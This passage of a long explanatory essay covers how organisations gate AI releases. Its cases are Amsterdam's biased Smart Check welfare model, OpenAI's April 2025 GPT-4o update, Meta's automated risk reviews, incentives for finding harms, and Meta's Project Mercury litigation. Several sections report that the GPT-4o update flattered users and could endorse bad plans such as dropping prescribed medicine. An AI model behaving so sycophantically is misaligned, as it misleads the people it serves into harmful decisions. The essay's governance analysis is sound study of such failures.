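The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. If the groups differ in how many applications deserve investigation, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on another. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was almost twice as likely to flag someone wrongly if that person had a non-Western nationality. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to flag women and Dutch people wrongly.

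The data scientists then changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the gap between nationalities nearly vanished. The gap between parents and other applicants, which they weren't trying to correct, got wider on the third measure in the table.

#### The council that objected

The city had also presented the project to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, before the first bias results, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's data was disproportionate, and that treating someone's age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. The city dropped age and some other variables but continued the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council's advice played a crucial role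 in development, and the council ceased to exist in 2024.

#### The pilot and the decision

During the pilot, in the spring and summer of 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers would normally flag about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have fixed the excess flagging, but it's less clear what would have fixed the bias.

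The city's evaluation was more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Outsiders can't fully settle the disagreement. Privacy law prevented the reporters from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests, and it couldn't reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports adds that the pilot had no comparison group because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening.

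Both accounts agree that the city couldn't rule out discrimination. Staff wanted about twelve more months to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project instead, and the city council agreed the following April. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, now marks Smart Check as out of use. But it still says the model treats groups more equally than staff do and picks applications better, and it doesn't give the pilot's results.

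### What a release rule has to settle

#### Tests that can block, with limits set in advance

In April 2025, OpenAI had evaluations that could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used newer tests, such as those for hallucination and deception, more to track progress than to stop a launch. A bad score on a sycophancy test might therefore have changed nothing. The team in Amsterdam, by contrast, took the bias tests seriously because they knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias.

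A blocking test also gives a team a strong reason to adjust the system until it passes. Smart Check passed after the reweighting and then failed with new applicants. A team should therefore repeat a blocking test on new cases after the last adjustment and treat the first pass as provisional.

The limit has to be set before anyone sees the results. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends this for dangerous capabilities, along with being prepared to pause if safeguards are missing. It matters for ordinary harms too. Someone choosing among Amsterdam's four measures after seeing the results could have defended the first model by pointing out that its flags were wrong less often for non-Dutch applicants. The measure, the groups, the sample size and the limit should all be set in advance, since changing any of them can turn a failure into a pass.

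Companies can still change a limit after publishing it. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as this doesn't raise the overall level of risk. The exception makes some sense, because holding back alone may protect nobody, but it also lets the least careful developer influence what the others require of themselves.

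#### Who can say no

The people closest to the harm, OpenAI's testers and the Participation Council, could give their views but not stop the release or the pilot. The alderman could stop Smart Check and, unlike whoever approved the GPT-4o update, had to defend it publicly to elected critics. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with a heavily biased algorithm.

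Giving the Participation Council a veto would have ended the project in March 2022 and saved most of the money. But the project manager doubted that it would have supported any version, in which case a veto would have amounted to a ban. Whether a city should profile welfare applicants is a political question, and it would have been better to put it to the elected council at the beginning. Its members heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. For narrower objections, a power to delay works better than a veto. Testers or affected people can delay a release for a fixed time, and then someone who doesn't gain from the launch decides.

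#### Who has to prove what

Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied during the pilot, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. These numbers are invented, but they give the same 22% difference. The gap is 2.25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so the true gap could be anything from just under 1 point against men to just over 5 points against women.

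The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. If critics have to prove discrimination, the system stays because the gap could be chance, but if the city has to prove that the gap is below 2 points, the system goes because the gap could be 5. OpenAI in effect put the burden on its testers, whose impression had to outweigh good ratings. Amsterdam required evidence that its model wasn't discriminating, and de Koning, the project manager, said the city could not "definitely" say that it wasn't.

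Putting the burden on the developer makes sense when the people at risk haven't chosen to take part and can't easily recover what they lose. But the test has to be large enough for a good system to pass. In this example, a pilot with 800 men and 800 women would fail the 2-point rule even if the measured gap were zero, because the margin of error is nearly 3 points. The city would have needed at least 1,700 men and 1,700 women.

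A deeper difficulty with demanding proof in advance is that you can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred, as the researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. A shadow test, in which the system scores real cases but nobody acts on the scores, can reduce the damage. Amsterdam's first test came close to this. It could have continued on new applications for the extra year that staff wanted, although investigators would have had to spend time checking cases for no immediate purpose.

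#### Warnings without numbers

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. The change is sensible, but it leaves open how strong a signal has to be. If any tester who feels uneasy can stop a release, managers will soon start choosing testers who rarely object.

A warning like "it feels off" should delay the release long enough for a closer look. The tester collects ten or so replies that caused the unease and writes down what is wrong with them, and a colleague turns them into a test. A warning should count for more if several testers reach it independently, or if it concerns something the ratings can't show. A company can also record each warning and what happened afterwards. After twenty releases, it would know how often its testers' unease had been justified, which would be a better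 guide than anyone's general opinion of intuition.

Putting an objection in writing helps somewhat. The Participation Council's letter got some variables removed, and members could still show reporters their papers years later, but the letter did not stop the pilot. OpenAI's Slack channel let people discuss the problem, but as far as the published accounts show, nobody had to answer them. A written objection is likely to have more effect if the person approving the release has to reply in writing before the launch. That person can still make the wrong decision, but can't say later that nobody raised the problem. Staff may hold back if they expect lawyers to read what they write, so the approver should have to answer every objection, including spoken ones.

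### A sample rule, applied to GPT-4o

A chatbot company could adopt the following rule for every update. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Before testing, the company lists the harms that can block a release, with a test and a limit for each. The list includes every behaviour that the company's own published standards tell the model to avoid.
2. The new version fails if it does worse than a fixed reference version by more than the limit. Good user ratings can't offset a failure.
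3. If two testers independently raise the same concern, the release waits up to five working days while the team turns their examples into a test.
4. If the result is unclear, the company may release the version to 1% of users and watch them, provided it can reverse any harm. Otherwise it waits.
5. A safety lead outside the product team decides whether the version has met the rule. Only the chief executive can overrule that decision, in a written reply to the objections that also goes to the board.
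6. If the company withdraws a version, the one that replaces it has to pass the same tests.

| Step | What OpenAI knew in April 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and it had no release test for it | No release until a test exists |
| 2 | No score | Unknown, but probably a failure, since users noticed the flattery almost immediately |
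| 3 | Some testers thought the model felt off | A hold until Thursday 1 May at the latest |
| 4 | It could restore an older model in about a day, but not undo what a user had done on the model's advice | A small release only if the test is unclear and excludes high-stakes conversations |
| 5 | Users liked the new version, and testers had doubts | Someone signs a reason for preferring the ratings |
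| 6 | It had a March version that was also too flattering | The March version needs a test too |

The missing test would not have taken long. A team could write prompts in which a user describes a bad plan, such as giving up a prescribed medicine, and count how often the model encourages it. If the reference version does so in 10% of cases and the new one in 20%, a test with about 200 prompts per version has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if flattery rarely leads to harm, the flattery itself was common enough for a small test to find. Georgetown Law also points to public test sets for sycophancy, which OpenAI could have used as a starting point.

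The sixth step would have been the hardest for OpenAI, which would have had to choose between an older model that was worse at maths and coding and a newer one that flattered people. It might reasonably have kept the March version for programmers and restored the older one for personal conversations, if its systems allowed this. Whatever the decision, someone would have had to make it openly.

Any rule written after a failure will catch that failure, so this exercise proves little about whether the rule is good. A fairer test would apply the rule to updates that turned out well, but only OpenAI has the testers' notes needed to do that. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. If testers had said that most of them felt off, the third step would have delayed useful work without separating good versions from bad ones.

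### What a wrong delay costs

Delaying a useful system also harms people, most of whom never find out what they missed. Patients in the Cleveland sepsis trial typically got antibiotics sooner if their doctors saw the alerts. If a hospital spends a year reviewing such alerts before using them, patients who develop sepsis that year may get antibiotics later than they could have.

Rejecting a system also means keeping whatever it would have replaced. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called stopping it "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people.

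One answer is that a model applies the same mistake to everyone, while caseworkers' mistakes vary. That is a reason to test models carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving caseworkers' decisions unexamined. If Lighthouse Reports' evaluation is right, Smart Check was no better than the caseworkers, and Amsterdam lost little by stopping it. If the city's own figures are right, some applicants now face investigations that the model would have spared them.

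A simple calculation can help decide when a hold is worth its cost. Let B be the daily benefit of a good new version and H the daily harm of a bad one, in the same units. Let p be the chance that the testers are right to worry, s the chance that an extra test would catch the problem, d the length of the hold in days, and D the number of days a bad version would otherwise stay in use. Leaving aside the chance that the test wrongly fails a good version, the hold is worthwhile if:

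p × s × H × D > (1 − p) × B × d

Suppose p is 20%, s is 80% and the hold lasts five days. If the company would otherwise notice the problem and withdraw the version after four days, as it did with the April update, the hold is worthwhile only if a bad day does more than six times as much harm as a good day does good. If the bad version would otherwise stay in use for 120 days, roughly the time from the March version to GPT-5, the hold is worthwhile even if a bad day does only about a fifth as much harm as a good day does good.

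So the objection to delay is strongest for faults that users notice at once and the company can quickly reverse, and weak for slow harms. Unfortunately, the fault that testers can describe most vividly is usually an obvious one. The calculation also trades harm against benefit, as a combined score does, so a company still needs guardrails for the worst harms.

### Release review in 2026

OpenAI has made its procedures for the most dangerous capabilities much more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. In research, the company keeps models in closed environments. Before and during staff use, it tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely. At release, it adds protections against misuse.

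OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them, and they put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says such documentation should be necessary even to continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, because the company believes AI has entered a new era. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, so its guidelines are only a beginning.

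The company's management still makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards before it advises on release. But thresholds set in advance do have consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time, so it needed stronger safeguards.

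These procedures concern catastrophes, as do the safety frameworks of twelve companies that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's 2026 governance framework defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 deaths in a year, each in a separate incident, would not meet that definition. But the framework also covers harmful manipulation, which may include some of what happened with GPT-4o, depending on how OpenAI interprets the term.

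For flattery and similar faults, the main protection is OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch. Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If they also look at release decisions, their work could show whether behavioural tests now stop releases.

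Meta, by contrast, has moved away from human review for its ordinary products. For years, risk assessors had to approve changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they reached billions of users. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported, citing internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks them to, but no longer by default.

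Meta said the change was meant to streamline decisions, that it was automating only low-risk ones, and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". It also audits the automated decisions. TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* quotes the company as saying it has invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can do only so much, but that people must be able to check the system. Meta's headquarters in Ireland still makes decisions for the European Union.

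Automating the review of minor changes, such as a button's colour, could give human reviewers more time for changes that matter, but it is hard to know which changes are minor. The documents show that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, which are hard to describe as low-risk. An honest team can also be wrong about its own change. OpenAI expected its April update to be "fairly subtle", and a product team answering a questionnaire about it might well have said the same.

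Audits can catch such mistakes if Meta picks the decisions at random and has people assess each one without seeing the system's answer. The audits would need to be quick, because they can't undo a launch that has already reached everyone. Much also depends on how carefully product teams answer the questions. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Krieger said most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and privacy is "not what they are primarily evaluated on". Meta judges its product teams partly by how quickly they launch products.

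## Changing what teams inside the organisation are rewarded for

If Meta judges a product team partly on how quickly it launches, the team has a reason to get through its risk questionnaire as fast as it can. A company can change this by rewarding people who look for harm, or by giving them the time, authority and tools to do it. There is little evidence about which changes work, since only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments. Practitioners' accounts can suggest why a change might help, but not how much.

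### Pay and performance goals

The most direct approach is to tie pay to harm, but a company can easily do this in a way that makes things worse. Suppose the hospital offers the team that runs its summary tool a quarterly bonus of $10,000, minus $200 for every recorded harmful omission. The tool makes 40 harmful omissions in a quarter. The team learns of 4 if it waits for complaints and finds 30 if it searches patients' records.

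| | Team waits for complaints | Team searches the records |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful omissions that occurred | 40 | 40 |
| Harmful omissions the team recorded | 4 | 30 |
| Bonus if the hospital deducts $200 for each one recorded | $9,200 | $4,000 |
| Bonus if the hospital pays $10,000 times the share found | $1,000 | $7,500 |

With the first bonus, searching costs the team $5,200. Suppose the team then fixes whatever caused the omissions, which halves them to 20 a quarter, and goes back to waiting for complaints. It hears about 2 omissions a quarter instead of 4 and gains $400 a quarter, so it needs more than three years to recover the money.

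The second bonus depends on the share of harms that the team finds and investigates properly. To estimate that share, a pharmacist outside the team checks a random sample of records for omissions and counts how many the team had already found and traced to a cause. A team with 40 omissions can earn as much as a team with 4, so neither has a reason to hide them.

The hospital shouldn't pay a fixed sum for each harm investigated, because a team could then earn more by leaving a fault in place or counting one error as three. But paying for the share of harms found gives the team no reason to prevent them, so the hospital still needs its guardrail on omissions, with someone outside the team doing the counting. The payment is also erratic when harms are rare. If the pharmacist's sample contains only four omissions, missing one costs the team $2,500. The hospital could get a steadier figure by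 having the team read a practice batch of old summaries that includes some known errors.

Narrow targets also tempt people to misreport. For *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma asked people to make words from sets of letters and report how many they had made. People who missed a specific target were more likely to overstate their results than people who had simply tried to do their best. This happened even when no money was at stake, and was most common among people who had only just missed. Findings from a word game may not carry over to a hospital, but a team that compiles its own harm count has the same opportunity to misreport.

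Rewarding good investigation holds people to account for how they reached a conclusion, rather than for the conclusion itself. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the psychological research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that having to justify a decision makes people more careful and self-critical mainly when they know about it before they make up their minds. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. It also helps if the people asking are well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how the decision was made. Their own views should be unknown, because people tend to say what their audience wants to hear. A review held the week before launch, by a manager who has promised customers the launch date, comes too late and is run by someone whose preferred answer is obvious.

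After state-backed hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards its security goals. It later made security part of every employee's performance review. It's hard to tell from outside what this achieved, because the company was running a much larger security programme at the same time and some break-ins may go undiscovered. Security is also an easier case than downstream harm, because customers who suffer from a breach can complain or leave.

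### Making resources depend on a review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review uses grant money as its incentive. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. Researchers applying to a large AI funding programme at the university had to state in writing the risks their project posed to society, to particular groups and to the wider world. They also had to give principles for reducing those risks and explain how their research design followed those principles. The organisers added this second requirement because early applicants tended to list harms and then argue that they were unlikely.

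The programme first chose the proposals it wanted to fund. A panel drawn from departments such as medicine, philosophy and computer science then reviewed them. At least two panel members read each proposal, and they could ask the researchers to respond. The programme released the money only once the review was complete, but it kept the final decision.

One team planned to build AI tutors that would keep students learning over the long term. The panel pointed out that a tutor could score well by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting poorer students, who drop out more often. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, to test it with diverse groups and to consult experts in educational equity.

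The Stanford Ethics and Society Review panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, asked for a further response on 16, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, it raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned. Everyone who answered a survey afterwards was willing to go through the review again, though some only if they had to, and 58% (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) said it had influenced the design of their project.

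The interviews are more informative. Of 16 researchers, four named a concrete change they had made, including one who was thinking of rebuilding the project around privacy. Six expected the review to influence later work, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher said it might have changed the design if the team hadn't already collected its data. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The organisers were also evaluating their own programme, although outsiders conducted the interviews.

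One engineer said their team knew that a panel would read its required statement and didn't want to be "embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms", so it spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology. The team had an informed audience and could still change its project, which is close to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend.

Another engineer, who had been through several rounds, complained of "busy work", meaning questions that were never going to change the design. Reviews also take up experts' time. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reports that the panel had considered over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, by November 2024. It argues that making the review compulsory brings in people who would never volunteer. Some then do more than they have to. A team developing software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised that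 someone could use it to design poisons, and came back to the panel for further advice.

A company could attach the same condition to anything its teams need. Bernstein and colleagues suggest permission to hire, and computing time would be an obvious choice for an AI team. But a company's panel would be less independent than Stanford's, because its members would work for the organisation that wants the product. Stanford's researchers can also seek other funding if they think the panel is being unreasonable, an option employees usually don't have.

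### What happens when the question comes at the end

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, asked about harm after researchers had finished their work. In 2020 it required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering possible good and bad consequences for society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) explains that the statement didn't count towards the page limit, but that researchers got little official guidance on how to write it.

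*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and ranged from just "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work, and among theory papers the figure was 25%. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, but this is a crude measure because authors also use negative words when they deny that a harm will occur. Some authors investigated possible harms thoroughly.

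Reviewers could also flag a paper for a team of ethics experts to examine. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021 the conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several on conditions. Authors had little reason to start on their impact statements early. In interviews by Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 16 of 25 industry researchers said they thought about a conference's impact statement only when the deadline was close.

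In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, explaining that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist still asks whether a paper discusses positive and negative effects on society. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, but its instructions, which appear in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), say it is "perfectly acceptable" to answer "No" with a proper justification. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers "No" and explains that it mentions a benefit but doesn't address any negative effects. This explanation only repeats the answer. That may be harmless in a statistics paper, but a riskier paper could give the same explanation.

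Stronger consequences may not solve the problem if they come late. Reviewers at ICLR, another large conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns while they decide whether to recommend it. Nishi and colleagues followed 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared in a new version. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for example by removing information that identified people or by adding safety tests.

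The researchers also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after their paper was rejected. New reviewers might not notice the problem when the paper was resubmitted. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before researchers collect their data.

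The study doesn't cover papers that ICLR accepted or projects that authors abandoned, where flags may have had more effect. Some of the flags were probably mistaken. At Stanford, four of 16 interviewees named a concrete change, which isn't clearly better than 17%, and the two figures measure different things. These results are therefore a weaker reason to ask early than the fact that researchers can still change a project they haven't carried out.

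### Making the work easier

Some people would look for harm if it took less effort. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan went through seven versions of their impact assessment template with the 25 researchers and 16 experts on impact assessment. The final version has 16 questions, which cover who might benefit or suffer and distinguish between harms caused by intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse. Researchers then choose the most serious risks and write down how they will address them or get someone else to.

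The 15 interns who tried the template took 81 minutes on average, with times ranging from 25 minutes to two and a half hours. Twelve said it had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should think about the harm their research might do. One was working on technology for blind people and had assumed it could do no harm. After filling in the template, this intern found some unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

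All 15 interns would recommend the template to others, but eight did not agree that they would use it again. Many found it too long. One said they would complete it "if properly incentivized", for instance if the team was going to discuss it in a meeting. The researchers didn't analyse what the interns wrote, because they wanted to protect the interns' unpublished work, so the study doesn't show whether the interns found the right harms.

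One expert said their organisation saw "a drastic improvement" in the quality of assessments when it told researchers that their manager and some senior executives would read them. This takes little effort, but it is one person's account, and Lerner and Tetlock's work suggests that researchers who think executives want good news may write more polished assessments that admit less.

In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues recommend building harm checks into work that teams already do, such as tracking experiments and reviewing a product before launch. They point out that academics often test their tools without the deadlines and other constraints of a real project. But two of the experts who helped with the template feared that a library of completed examples would encourage researchers to copy answers without thinking about their own projects.

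### Time, ownership and reporting lines

Even a short assessment takes time that a product team would rather spend on something else. If ten people each set aside half a day a week, the team gives up the equivalent of one full-time job. That time is protected only if the person responsible for the launch date can't take it back. One researcher described a vision model that recognised only two genders. The research team wanted to address this before releasing the model, but a product manager was pressing them to move quickly.

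The evidence for protected time is mostly indirect and comes from people who say they lack it. However, the review cites a study in which testing for fairness had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their employers supported them in learning the tools. Time alone may not be enough. If promotions still depend on launches, the two-task model predicts that people will use the free half-day to catch up on their main work.

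Someone also needs to be responsible for harms after launch, when the people who built the product have moved on to the next one. Deng and colleagues recommend defined roles, dedicated staff and a clear route for raising concerns, because otherwise the work depends on goodwill. At the benefits office, a named official could be required to check the payment records three months after launch and have the power to suspend the holds. One of the template's expert advisers thought researchers could hand a problem to someone else if they recorded who that was.

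Naming an owner can backfire in two ways. Colleagues may stop looking for harm because it is now somebody else's job. If the office blames the owner for every harm that is found, the owner is in the same position as the hospital team with the first bonus. It would be fairer to judge owners on how soon they find a problem and what they do next. An owner who changes jobs should have to hand over any open cases by name.

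Independent reporting lines protect evaluators from managers who want to launch, but distance can make evaluators easy to ignore. One industry researcher described a team that built facial recognition into tools for the company's own workers and disregarded the research group's guidelines. The team reported to a general manager outside research, so, the researcher said, "they can basically ignore us". Evaluators therefore need both a separate manager and a way to take disagreements to someone senior to both sides. Some companies have set up review boards for purposes like this, but the review found that such boards are rare and often lack clear authority, money or a place in the development process.

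### Credit for finding problems

People also consider how raising a problem will affect their careers. A junior researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm had thought about how people, especially those under 18, might misuse it, but kept quiet because the manager was excited about the project. The researcher told Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan about not wanting to be "a buzz killer". Another interviewee said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from telling their managers about possible harms. If a company has recently laid off ethics researchers, a small bonus probably won't be enough to persuade the remaining staff to speak up.

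Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan recommend that companies include harm assessment in job descriptions and performance reviews. For example, an engineer could support a promotion case with a harm they had found and what the team did about it. None of these studies tested whether such credit changes behaviour. It would probably encourage some trivial or exaggerated findings, so a colleague on another team should confirm each one. Engineers should get the same credit for a thorough search that finds nothing, so that they are not tempted to report harms that aren't real.

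Managers can also make it less awkward to raise concerns. Before a design meeting, they could ask everyone to write down one way the product might hurt someone. The junior researcher would then have raised the concern in answer to a question, without seeming to spoil the mood.

### Meeting the people affected

Contact with affected people gives a team information, and it may also change how much the team cares. In the best-known evidence, *Impact and the Art of Motivation Maintenance* (Grant and colleagues, 2007) found that university fundraisers who briefly met a student whose scholarship depended on their work later spent more time on the phone and raised more money than colleagues who hadn't. But those fundraisers met someone they had helped. An engineer who meets someone the product has harmed might work harder to fix it, or might become defensive.

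AI companies mostly keep contact between developers and users indirect. Since 2023, studies have described more companies involving users in testing and auditing, and some teams now pass customers' reports to the people who audit the product. But developers usually deal with users through user researchers, and tend to do so after the main features are settled. Managers are also often reluctant to show outsiders unfinished features.

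The benefits office could start by having each developer spend a morning a month listening to claimants' calls, with the callers' permission. It should combine this with figures from its records, because one distressing call about a rare fault could otherwise take up a month of work while a more common harm that nobody phones about continues.

### Persuading managers to pay for it

Somebody has to persuade a manager to agree to any of this. Deng and colleagues found four motivators that practitioners use or suggest.

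- **Less effort.** Better tools and training reduce the hours and expertise that the work requires, so managers have less to give up.
- **Long-term profit and reputation.** Practitioners argue that avoiding harm keeps customers' trust and prevents expensive legal trouble later. Many called this one of their main strategies.
- **Customer demand.** In two studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it.
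- **Regulation.** Practitioners present the work as a condition of doing business in a regulated market. Laws that haven't yet taken effect can help too.

The review warns against relying too heavily on profit to argue for ethical practices. Some companies have adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and others have followed ethical practices only when it suited the business. Practitioners in many studies said that such arguments were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. This makes sense because a manager who pays for an evaluation to protect the company's reputation has a reason to stop once the company looks responsible.

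Customer demand has a similar limit, because neither the benefits claimant nor the hospital patient is the vendor's customer. Making assessments easier helps teams look for harm to anyone, but it doesn't give a reluctant manager a reason to start. Practitioners can still talk about money, which may be what gets the first budget approved. But they should try to have the scope agreed in writing at the same time, including checks for harm to people who aren't customers, so that it doesn't shrink when those checks stop being good for business.

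### Trying an incentive out first

A company with enough product teams could test an incentive, such as protected time and credit for good investigations, by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the teams while the rest carried on as before. Six months later, outside reviewers who didn't know which teams had received the incentive would look for a serious harm in each product and check whether the team had already found it.

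Suppose the company expects 30% of ordinary teams to find the harm, and 70% of teams with the incentive. It would need about 21 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the incentive raised the figure only to 50%, it would need about 90 in each group, and few companies have that many teams. A smaller company could introduce the incentive to a few teams at a time, in random order, and compare teams that have it with those still waiting. It would learn less from this than from a large trial, but more than from asking the teams whether they liked the new system.

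## Pressure from courts, regulators, customers and outside evaluators

A company can drop its internal incentives to look for harm when profits fall or a new manager takes over. It has less control over lawsuits, laws, customers' contracts and tests by outsiders. But outside pressure can also make a company less willing to look for harm, because a court may later read its researchers' findings. Meta's research on its own users is the best-documented case.

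### Project Mercury

In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey company Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes Meta's internal documents about the study, which lawyers for US school districts obtained while suing the company. The lawyers say that Meta called off further work, published nothing, and blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect. Another feared that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

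Meta says it stopped Mercury because the method was flawed. Legal Reader quotes a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, as saying that the study was a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that they couldn't. Someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may report feeling better without it only because they expected to. This is a real weakness, since participants know they have given up Facebook. It is also a reason to design a better study, which the lawyers say Meta didn't do.

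Meta did take part in a larger study that year. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments from the weeks before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. The difference for Instagram was 0.04. Both effects are small, but they are in the same direction as Mercury's. The study's publication also shows that Meta didn't suppress all such research, although it had agreed in advance to let academics control what the papers said.

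### The 2026 trial and settlement

A group of states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and of hiding what it knew. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. The privacy group EPIC reports that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research, which they obtained through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

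*Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports testimony by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, that internal studies found young users had harmful experiences much more often than the company publicly acknowledged. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports testimony by another witness, a former Meta data scientist, about an Instagram tool that reminded people to take a break. About two teenagers in a thousand used the tool, and the data scientist told the jury that Meta had rejected a proposal to turn it on by default because of the company's core metrics.

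Meta and the states settled on 26 August, in the second week. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the $17.1 billion deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, though some early reports call it a proposal. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* also dates the judgment to 26 August. Meta denies the states' allegations, and because it settled, no jury decided whether they were true.

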